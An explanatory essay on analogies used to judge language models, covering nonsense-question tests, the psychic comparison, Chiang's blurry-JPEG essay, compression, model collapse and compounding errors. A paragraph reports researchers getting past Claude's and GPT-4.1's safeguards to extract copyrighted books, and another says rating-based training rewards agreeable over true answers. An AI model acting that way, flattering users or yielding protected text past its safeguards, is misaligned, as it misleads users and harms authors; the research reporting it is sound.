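In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *The Economist* nonsense questions that he and David Bender had asked GPT-3. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Sejnowski quotes Hofstadter's verdict in *Brains and AI*. The answers were "cluelessly clueless" in Hofstadter's view, because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He was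 describing GPT-3, not setting a limit for later models, and by 2023 he had changed his mind about where the technology was heading.

Sejnowski asked GPT-3 some of the questions again using two prompts. Both described it as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and the second added that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to questions that were nonsense.

| Question | No warning | With the warning |
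|---|---|---|
| Where was the 1992 Olympics held? | Barcelona | Barcelona |
| What's the world record for walking across the English Channel? | 10 hours and 33 minutes | Nonsense |
| When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt? | 1978 | Nonsense |

Sejnowski concluded that GPT-3 had been playing along with the questioner. In his "mirror hypothesis", a model reflects the intelligence and expectations of whoever is talking to it. He gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the company's LaMDA model that he assumed it wanted people to know it was sentient, and got enthusiastic agreement. The hypothesis is close to the parlour-trick view, except that it implies a questioner can make a model look either cleverer or more stupid than it is.

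The obvious objection is that the warning makes it easier to spot nonsense without understanding the question, while someone who understood bridges wouldn't need a warning. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a forum post about these questions, gave rough numbers. If one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense, becoming 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense takes evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear with a nonsense question as with a sensible one. If a warning raises the starting probability to one in three, the evidence need only be eight times as likely. A superficial cue, such as two words that rarely appear together, might then be enough.

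Other experiments partly support this objection. In 2020, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* gave GPT-3 a similar warning and several examples, and it flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed only the question of how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also get wrong. But it also flagged "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because one of the nonsense examples mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

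Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, and wrote a prompt that allowed it to answer, say "I don't know", or call the question nonsense. GPT-3 did better than chance in a small sample, but not reliably. It responded "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on both 7 and 8 April 2024.

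In 2022, GPT-3 could detect nonsense to some extent, though much less well than a person can, and it seldom did so unless the prompt called for it. This is less favourable to the model than Sejnowski's reading, and it doesn't fit Hofstadter's either.

Later models didn't need the warning for these questions. A commenter on the same forum post reported in late 2022 that the new ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's examples without it. Someone who later tried the bridge question on the free version of ChatGPT got the reply that the bridge "has never been transported across Egypt". By then the questions were famous and a good answer could have come from text about Hofstadter's article, so a fair test needs new nonsense questions.

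The Channel question also had some basis in fact. Another commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker once walked from France to England through the tunnel in about 11 hours.

### Word grids and the Game of Life

In *What can LLMs never do?*, the writer Rohit Krishnan (2024) first admitted that models had passed every earlier test of this sort "with flying colours". He wanted tasks that were easy to set and check but still hard to do. One was to fill a grid of three by three, four by four or five by five letters so that the rows and columns form words. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of the time, both failed. Telling them their earlier answers didn't help much, because they often started the whole grid again instead of changing the wrong letter.

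He also tried cellular automata, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule turns one row or grid of cells into the next. After further training on one-dimensional rules with rows of 32 cells, a GPT model could apply them to rows of that length but not to rows of 64 or 96. It could not learn the Game of Life even on an eight-by-eight grid. Krishnan took this as evidence that the model had learned to imitate the results without learning the rules.

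Krishnan's explanation was that a model produces each token in a single pass and can't stop, notice a mistake and go back, "unless that process also is detailed in the training data". He expected developers to get around this in part by linking models together, with repeated checking and an external memory. He thought the result might approach general intelligence in several fields but still wouldn't generalise beyond its training data.

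The exception in his explanation proved important. Five months after his essay, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, whose training rewarded this kind of checking and backtracking. The announcement included a six-by-six crossword that o1 completed by working through candidate words and rejecting those that didn't fit. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't establish a success rate, but it is the same sort of puzzle as Krishnan's grids, and larger. He had identified a real weakness in the models of early 2024, but training could reduce it.

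### What one failed prompt can show

A failed prompt shows that a particular model, with particular settings and wording, gave a bad answer once. At most settings a model chooses its words partly at random, so the failure may not recur, and a model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will still sometimes get it wrong. A tester would need to see 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a given prompt is below 10%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05, and none of the answers that made these tests famous came with that many.

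Even 29 failures would be evidence about only one wording, and the model may do much better with a slightly different prompt. For example, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* retried Marcus's older questions with an introduction saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking was answering them, and GPT-3 got them right.

Successes need checking as well. Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered two options, "dangerous" and "safe", but a random guess between the two would be right half the time.

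They also objected, more convincingly, that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. Someone who doesn't know whether a drink is safe can't keep rephrasing the question until the answer is correct. A failed prompt is therefore useful evidence about whether to rely on a model, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability, and much worse evidence that all later models will lack it.

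A prize is a better way to test a claim that a model will never do something, because it gives strangers a financial reason to look for a prompt that works. In April 2024 the software engineer Victor Taelin announced that GPTs would "NEVER" solve his A::B problem, a puzzle about simplifying strings of symbols by fixed rules, and offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong. According to Krishnan, someone claimed the money within the day.

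### The psychic's con

In 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer and writer, worked out the most detailed version of the parlour-trick argument. His essay *The LLMentalist Effect* compares a chat with a language model to a cold reading, in which a stage psychic seems to know things about a stranger. He thinks the technology industry built the trick by accident, and he matches it to the con step by step:

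1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics seldom pay to see a psychic, and people who are already excited about AI spend the most time with chatbots.
2. Someone sets the scene. The psychic has a reputation and a stage, and the chatbot arrives amid talk of thinking machines.
3. The psychic narrows things down from a person's age, clothes and manner. The chatbot gets its context from the prompt.
4. The psychic tries out a few statements to find someone responsive. Chatbot users do this part themselves, because those who get nothing from it leave and those who are impressed carry on.
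5. The psychic makes statements that sound specific but would suit many people, and the listener connects them to their own life. Bjarnason argues that training on human ratings pushes a model towards answers of this kind, since raters reward whatever feels right to them.
6. The listener remembers the hits, forgets the misses and leaves convinced.

Each step depends on a person who wants the answer to fit. The comparison therefore predicts that the effect will disappear when the judge has no stake in the conversation and doesn't know who wrote the answer. It should also disappear on unseen questions with one fixed answer, because goodwill can't make a wrong number right. Like Pfungst's test, both conditions remove the person's influence on the result.

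Exam results are harder to explain as a parlour trick than GPT-3's news articles. The articles had fooled readers about half the time, but a defender of the comparison could reply that a parlour trick only has to sound convincing. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average graded them half a class higher than real students' work.

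The results are clearer still on questions with fixed answers. GPT-3 did well on three-digit sums that hardly ever appeared in its training data, and reasoning models later earned a gold-medal score on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where examiners check proofs for gaps. A psychic's methods would not help with either task, so Bjarnason's comparison fails as a general account of what the models do.

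The comparison with a psychic is still a good account of how people misjudge language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for life advice and then decides whether it was wise is much like the psychic's customer. The fifth step also describes a problem with ratings, which can reward agreeable answers over true ones.

### Invented answers in 2025 and 2026

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world", and Marcus correctly expected the unreliability to outlast the particular examples. OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reports a test in which the models answered questions about public figures from memory. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. The test is meant to provoke errors, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but they show that a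 newer and generally more capable model can hallucinate more than an older one.

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* is a larger version of Hofstadter's experiment. It tests whether models object to questions that sound professional but make no sense. Results for the chat version of GPT-5.5, a far more capable model than the one Hofstadter tested, were added in May 2026, nearly four years after the Golden Gate Bridge question. The model clearly objected to only 8 of the 55 questions in the first edition, partly challenged 20 and answered the other 27 as if they made sense. On the 100 questions in the second edition, it clearly objected to 34, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

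Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic's worse at detecting nonsense. A model that puts more reasoning into answering a question may be less likely to reject it.

Anthropic's models did much better. According to *The Stack's Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when new Claude models began objecting to more than 70% of it. Some of that gap may be due to style. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* examined 8,000 of the benchmark's responses and found that the scoring heavily rewards a clear refusal to engage, so a model that spots the problem but tries to help anyway could score badly.

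Even so, such a large difference between models that all predict tokens suggests that whether a model answers nonsense questions depends a good deal on how developers train it. Arena agrees, and calls detecting nonsense a trainable skill that doesn't come automatically with size or reasoning. Hofstadter and Marcus were right that fluent models would answer questions they should have rejected. Models kept doing this for years while they improved at almost everything else, which fits Arena's view. But the Claude results are evidence against treating it as a permanent limit.

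## Lossy compression: the blurry JPEG

Marcus and Hofstadter found that models invent answers, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed a mechanism. His essay appeared in *The New Yorker* in February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Kottke blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes the essay's central passage, which calls ChatGPT "a blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web".

A JPEG file is smaller than the original photograph because the format discards some of the information. The encoder divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones roughly or not at all. Software can fill a gap in an image by interpolation, estimating the missing part from what lies on either side. Chiang thought ChatGPT did this with text. Asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of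 Independence, it would write something between an account of a lost sock and the Declaration. The programmer Simon Willison's note on the essay, also titled *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, quotes Chiang's joke that people had discovered a "blur" tool for paragraphs.

Chiang uses the comparison to explain why ChatGPT paraphrases, which he attributes to its no longer having the exact words, and why it hallucinates, which he attributes to its filling gaps with plausible material. Readers mistake the paraphrasing for understanding, he argues, because a student who can put a lesson in their own words has usually understood it. His example was a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company that saved space by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. When someone copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy gave all three as 14.13. The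 wrong numbers were legible, so readers had no warning of the error.

### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and compression is exact, and much older than LLMs. Dividing the training penalty, −ln *p*, by ln 2 gives −log₂ *p*, which is the number of bits an ideal code needs for a token of probability *p*. Here are two invented models coding the same four tokens:

| Token | Weaker model | Bits | Better model | Bits |
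|---|---|---|---|---|
| put | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| kettle | 1/256 | 8 | 1/16 | 4 |
| on | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole text | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/256 | 8 |

The better model gives the text a higher probability, so the text needs half as many bits. A method called arithmetic coding uses the probabilities to encode the text as a file. It starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a stretch as long as its probability. It keeps the stretch for "put", divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for each later token. After four tokens the better model's stretch is 1/256 long, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing down such a number takes about 8 bits and at most 10.

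The receiver runs the same model, works out the same stretches and recovers the tokens. A surprising token gets a narrow stretch and takes more bits, but the receiver still recovers it exactly. Used this way, a language model is a *lossless* compressor, unlike a JPEG encoder.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this on data that the models were not built for. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mostly on text, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

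These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the model included, the total was about 1,409% of the original size, which makes this method impractical for sending a single file.

The results for images and speech don't fit the blurry JPEG analogy very well. A degraded copy of the web's text would do little to help predict the brightness of the next pixel. The models seem to have picked up the pattern from the earlier part of each patch or recording, which took broad training. A small network that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the image data when used to compress it.

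*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) identifies the kind of compression that is equivalent to prediction. A compressor is monotone if its codes sort in the same alphabetical order as the texts they encode. The paper proves that any efficient next-token predictor yields an efficient monotone compressor that is at most 2 bits worse on average over a whole text, and that any such compressor yields a predictor that is no worse. Without the order condition, the second result fails, given a standard assumption in cryptography that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A perfect compressor could then exist from which nobody could efficiently extract a good predictor. This helps to explain why text generators built from ordinary compression programs such as gzip are so poor.

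The theorem applies to every next-token predictor, good or bad, so we can infer no more about a model's limits from "it is only compression" than from "it only predicts the next token".

### How much fits in the weights

The loss Chiang had in mind occurs because the developer ships the trained weights (the parameters) without the training text, and nobody can recover all of that text from the weights.

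The size of the loss is easy to estimate for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because Meta published the number of training tokens, 15 trillion, though not the text itself. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) puts the text at about 7 terabytes, but that would be half a byte per token. At a more usual four bytes per token, it is about 60 terabytes. The weights are 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the text is nearly 4,000 times larger. A photograph from a 12-megapixel camera, reduced by the same factor, would be a file of about 10 kilobytes.

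Lossless compression could not fit the training text into the weights. At the rate Llama 2 achieved on Wikipedia, the text would still take up more than 5 terabytes, over 300 times the size of the weights, so Chiang was right that most of the wording must be lost.

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can store. A correct output doesn't always come from memory, since a model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have seen the answer in training or may have calculated it. To rule out calculation, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they increased the amount of data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

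Other set-ups give different estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in its own experiments with random data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is several times larger than any model Morris and colleagues trained, but if their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for it, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly one part in 17,000 of its training text, or one bit for every 500 tokens.

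### Whole books

Language models can reproduce some texts exactly, despite an average of one bit per 500 tokens. For those texts, Chiang was wrong to write that anyone looking for an exact sequence of bits "won't find it; all you will ever get is an approximation".

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and it reproduced the rest of the book almost word for word. They had much less success with some other books. They tended to have more success with more popular books, probably because those appear many times in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books,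 and a few in full. The amount memorised varied widely between books and between models.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from all four they tested in 2025. In their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel, they got 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%.

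Some of what models store resembles a JPEG. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that one model had essentially no chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but an 86% chance of continuing it with at most five small edits. Tests that count only exact matches miss cases like this.

A JPEG encoder treats all parts of a picture in much the same way, so the blur is fairly even. Language models store text very unevenly. They retain a few famous books almost word for word, while most web pages leave only their contribution to general patterns. The comparison correctly suggests that some of the text remains in the weights, but it is a bad guide to which parts.

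Courts have had to decide whether what a model retains from its training data counts as a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German body that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI about song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics in the output and the lyrics memorised in the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights did not store the photographs it had learned from.

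Two American rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Neither settled whether a model's weights contain copies of the books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the writers in both cases had not produced convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Later extraction studies provide that kind of evidence, but if a book can be extracted only by defeating the safeguards, a court may not be persuaded that ordinary users get copies.

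### Chiang's prediction about GPT-4

Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would have "made every effort to exclude" text written by ChatGPT or any other language model when it assembled the training text for GPT-4. If so, he wrote, this would unintentionally confirm that the comparison with lossy compression was useful, because a JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

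OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of how the company built the dataset, so outsiders can't check what it excluded from pre-training, the first stage of training. The cutoff date alone would have excluded nearly all of ChatGPT's writing. The vast majority of the pre-training data ended in September 2021, according to the report, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Text from GPT-3 was already on the web by 2021, but there was far less of it. The absence of ChatGPT's text would therefore not be evidence that OpenAI thought the text was harmful.

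OpenAI used model-generated text in post-training, the opposite of what Chiang expected. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes a procedure for reducing one kind of hallucination. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the false statements in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them, with up to five further attempts if errors remained. OpenAI added the resulting pairs of better and worse answers to the training data for the model that scored GPT-4's responses. It also added synthetic examples of well-phrased refusals to the fine-tuning data. OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination together raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to about 60% on evaluations such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These measures also used answers that users had flagged, so the gain can't be attributed to synthetic data alone.

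The prediction failed for post-training and remains open for pre-training, which is probably what Chiang meant. Even a correct prediction would only weakly support the analogy. A developer might leave model-written text out of training data because it is repetitive or contains errors, whether or not the model resembles a JPEG.

### Photocopies of photocopies

The worry behind the prediction was reasonable, and researchers soon confirmed part of it. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This degradation is called model collapse.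 When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round, the models degraded much less.

Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, analyzes a simple case in which each model learns only how often each token occurs, from *N* tokens that the previous model drew at random. The measure of diversity is *V* = 1 − Σ*q*ᵢ², the chance that two random draws differ, where *q*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. On average, each generation multiplies *V* by (1 − 1/*N*).

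Rare tokens disappear first. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand and the next model is trained on a thousand tokens sampled from the current one, there is a 37% chance that the token doesn't appear in the sample. Its probability then falls to zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Larger samples slow the loss, and with infinitely large samples each model would copy the previous one perfectly.

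Collapse depends on discarding the old data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models, either replacing the data in each round or adding the new text to everything that came before. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth had ten times the error of the first. With accumulation, the error never exceeded about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of the first generation. Their experiments with language models gave similar results. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up as new ones appear.

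By then developers were deliberately training models on model-written text. Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and drew much of its training data from the output of larger models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o. It outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%), which is hard to reconcile with Chiang's photocopy analogy. On short questions about obscure facts, though, phi-4 answered 3% correctly and GPT-4o 39%. Much of that gap must come from phi-4's size, since a smaller model has less room for facts, but Microsoft also reported that trial models trained purely on synthetic data knew less and hallucinated more.

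Training on paraphrased text doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, however. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested training a model on reference text paraphrased by an earlier model, which is very nearly the photocopier case. It trained one version of its Kimi K2 model on the original text ten times, and another once on each of ten paraphrases that it had checked against the original for accuracy. The version trained on paraphrases answered about 29% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 24% for the other. Models seem to learn a fact better from several different wordings than from one wording repeated.

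These developers choose which outputs to keep, check them, and mix them with human writing, so their process differs from the loop that Shumailov and colleagues ran. Chiang had suggested judging a language model by whether a company was willing to train a new model on the text it generated. By that standard, the models have improved a good deal since 2023.

### Compression and generalisation

Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, answered Chiang soon after the essay came out. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* he accepts that both are lossy compression but denies that this counts against language models. Cho thinks of a compressor as replacing one probability distribution with a simpler one that resembles it. The simpler distribution may miss things that were common in the original, or give weight to things that were never there. The second error is bad in a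 photograph, because nobody wants a picture of something that wasn't in front of the camera. In a language model, it allows good sentences that nobody has written before, but also false ones. Cho therefore calls the mismatch a blessing, and thinks the useful question is which ingredients of training make the additions good.

The experiments by Morris and colleagues fit this view. When they trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models largely memorised small datasets. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and began to learn patterns it could reuse. Limited capacity, which makes a JPEG blurry, therefore led the models to generalise.

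Chiang pointed out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He argued that GPT-3 had clearly not worked out those rules, since it failed to carry the 1 even though the web is full of explanations of carrying. Later base models largely overcame that weakness, but Gemma-2-2b had no general rule for addition, so a model may learn something between a table of answers and a calculator.

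In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A JPEG of a street map meets only the first condition, because the file does not use its information about the streets to do anything. Yetman argues that language models meet all four in at least some cases, and leaves open whether this amounts to understanding.

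Domenic Denicola, a software developer, objected that the JPEG comparison gives people the wrong expectations, and preferred to call a language model a simulator that can play many characters. Denicola's example was a chatbot that fails a word problem when answering as itself but solves it when asked to play an algebra teacher, whereas a blurry picture would be equally blurry both times. "Simulator" is also an analogy, and readers can infer too much from it too.

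### Shannon, Solomonoff and self-improvement

In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, Zenil argues that language models are the wrong kind of compressor to improve themselves without limit, and that the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, is therefore not near.

The argument contrasts Claude Shannon's idea of compression, which gives short codes to whatever is frequent, with Ray Solomonoff's, which looks for short programs that would generate the data. The digits of π look random to a Shannon compressor, but a short program can print any number of them. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program *p* that produces the data and weights each one by 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can calculate the predictor's output exactly.

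Zenil shows that next-token training does not by itself aim at Solomonoff's ideal. The average penalty is *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P*‖*Q*), where *H*(*P*) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text and *D* measures how far the model's distribution *Q* is from the text's distribution *P*. The penalty is lowest when *Q* equals *P*, and it does not reward short programs. This is correct, but it applies only to the training objective. Zenil grants that the trained network might still have learned to run something like Solomonoff's procedure.

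The theorem about self-improvement concerns a model that trains on a mixture of real data and its own output. At step *t* the mixture is

*P*′ₜ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ,

where αₜ is the share of fresh real data. In the January version, Zenil argued that if αₜ shrinks towards zero, nothing pulls the model back to reality. Small errors then add up like the steps of a random walk, and the model drifts away. Since a self-improving AI would eventually have to rely on its own output, the paper concluded, it would collapse instead of taking off.

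A revised version withdraws part of this, stating that the share of real data can fall toward zero without causing collapse. Without sampling noise, each step multiplies the model's distance from *P* by (1 − αₜ). If the real share αₜ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the distance after *n* steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1) of its original value, so the error goes to zero along with the share. With sampling noise, the result also depends on sample size and how much old data the developer keeps.

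The bigger weakness is the assumption that a self-improving system learns only from its own output. A program that runs code, a proof checker or a laboratory measurement can reveal a model's errors, even if the model wrote all of its training data. The January version made an exception for systems whose "ground truth" is built into a formal, executable environment, but held that open-ended subjects have no perfect checker. That exception already covers mathematics and much of programming, where developers reward reasoning models for answers that a program has verified.

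Zenil's later experiments support the distinction. Small systems had to work out which short program was producing a sequence. One that learned only from its own predictions stayed at 54% accuracy on unseen parts of the sequence, though it agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted. One that could check randomly chosen predictions against the real sequence reached 99%, and one that chose which predictions to check reached 100%. These are toy problems, but the results suggest that outside checking caused the higher accuracy.

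The revised paper says that an AI could be highly autonomous and still keep testing itself against the world, and it gives no date or probability for a singularity. Its remaining argument, that a model cannot improve just by imitating itself, is sound. That argument leaves open how much a model can improve in subjects such as history or strategy, where checking is slow, expensive or disputed.

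## Autocomplete: errors that add up and text without a plan

A phone's autocomplete adds one plausible word at a time, never goes back to correct an earlier word, and doesn't work towards any particular ending. People who compare language models to it have inferred that mistakes must pile up as a model writes, and that the model can't plan what it will write.

The best-known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He objects to relying on predicting text one token at a time, but not to prediction in general. In a January 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he called the ability to predict the essence of intelligence and said intelligence might well be "just statistics".

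### Errors that compound

LeCun made the argument in talks and posts during 2023. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his July keynote at MIT, gives it in one line. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

LeCun defines *e* as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. The tree has a branch for every acceptable continuation, so a harmless change of wording doesn't count as an error.

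If *e* is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, has a probability of about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of being right. The probability falls to one half after 69 tokens. LeCun concluded that training could reduce *e* but never eliminate the problem. He wrote that a real solution would have to keep the models' fluency but abandon autoregression, the prediction of each token from the ones before it.

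Making *e* smaller helps a great deal, however, even if the formula is exactly right:

| Error rate per token | Length at which half of answers are right | Chance that 1,000 tokens are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 90% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 tokens | 99% |

The length in the middle column is roughly 0.69/*e*, so dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the length by ten. Some of LeCun's supporters replied that halving the error rate would be a huge achievement but would only double the length. That is true, but if developers halve the error rate every few months, the length grows exponentially.

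The formula also assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that the last two assumptions hold for the systems people run.

The first assumption is wrong because some tokens matter much more than others. In *Process vs. Product*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2023) cites a Microsoft researcher's estimate that text requires reasoning only once every 20 or 30 words. If a 1,000-token answer had 40 places where it could go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, it would be right 67% of the time.

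LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). In at least one experiment, errors were not independent, and this made the models perform worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, published in September 2025 by Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues, tested whether models can carry out a long task when given the plan. The researchers gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier turns with versions that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes these turns contained, the more the model made later. Larger models had the same problem.

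Earlier mistakes had little effect on reasoning models, which worked through each turn afresh before answering. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps of the task in a single turn.

The most important assumption is that a model can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step and, after a mistake, repairs it with probability *r* at each later step. The chance that it is on track then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*), however long the text gets. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, that is about 95%. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a similar point, that if a model can revise a wrong answer as it writes, the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer.

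Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they can go back over earlier steps. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose as the same model used more computing to work through the problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how a base model could learn to work this way. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results in the required format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, and its answers grew to thousands of tokens. It began to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and recheck an earlier step.

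Both o1 and R1-Zero are autoregressive, so LeCun was wrong that long answers would stay unreliable until developers abandoned that design. His related claim in the MIT talk, that such models cannot be made factual, has held up better, since models still invent facts. But compounding errors don't explain this very well, because models also invent facts in one-line answers.

### Tasks that take hours

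Tokens are an awkward unit for practical work, and the best evidence on long tasks uses hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure it used up to the summer of 2026. METR paid professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took when they succeeded. It then ran an agent on each task six times, fitted a curve to the agent's success rate against the human times, and found where the curve crossed 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and when agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people.

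In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These results are compatible with a version of LeCun's formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fitted METR's early data. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Errors compound as LeCun said,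 and a horizon 27 times longer requires a failure rate 27 times lower.

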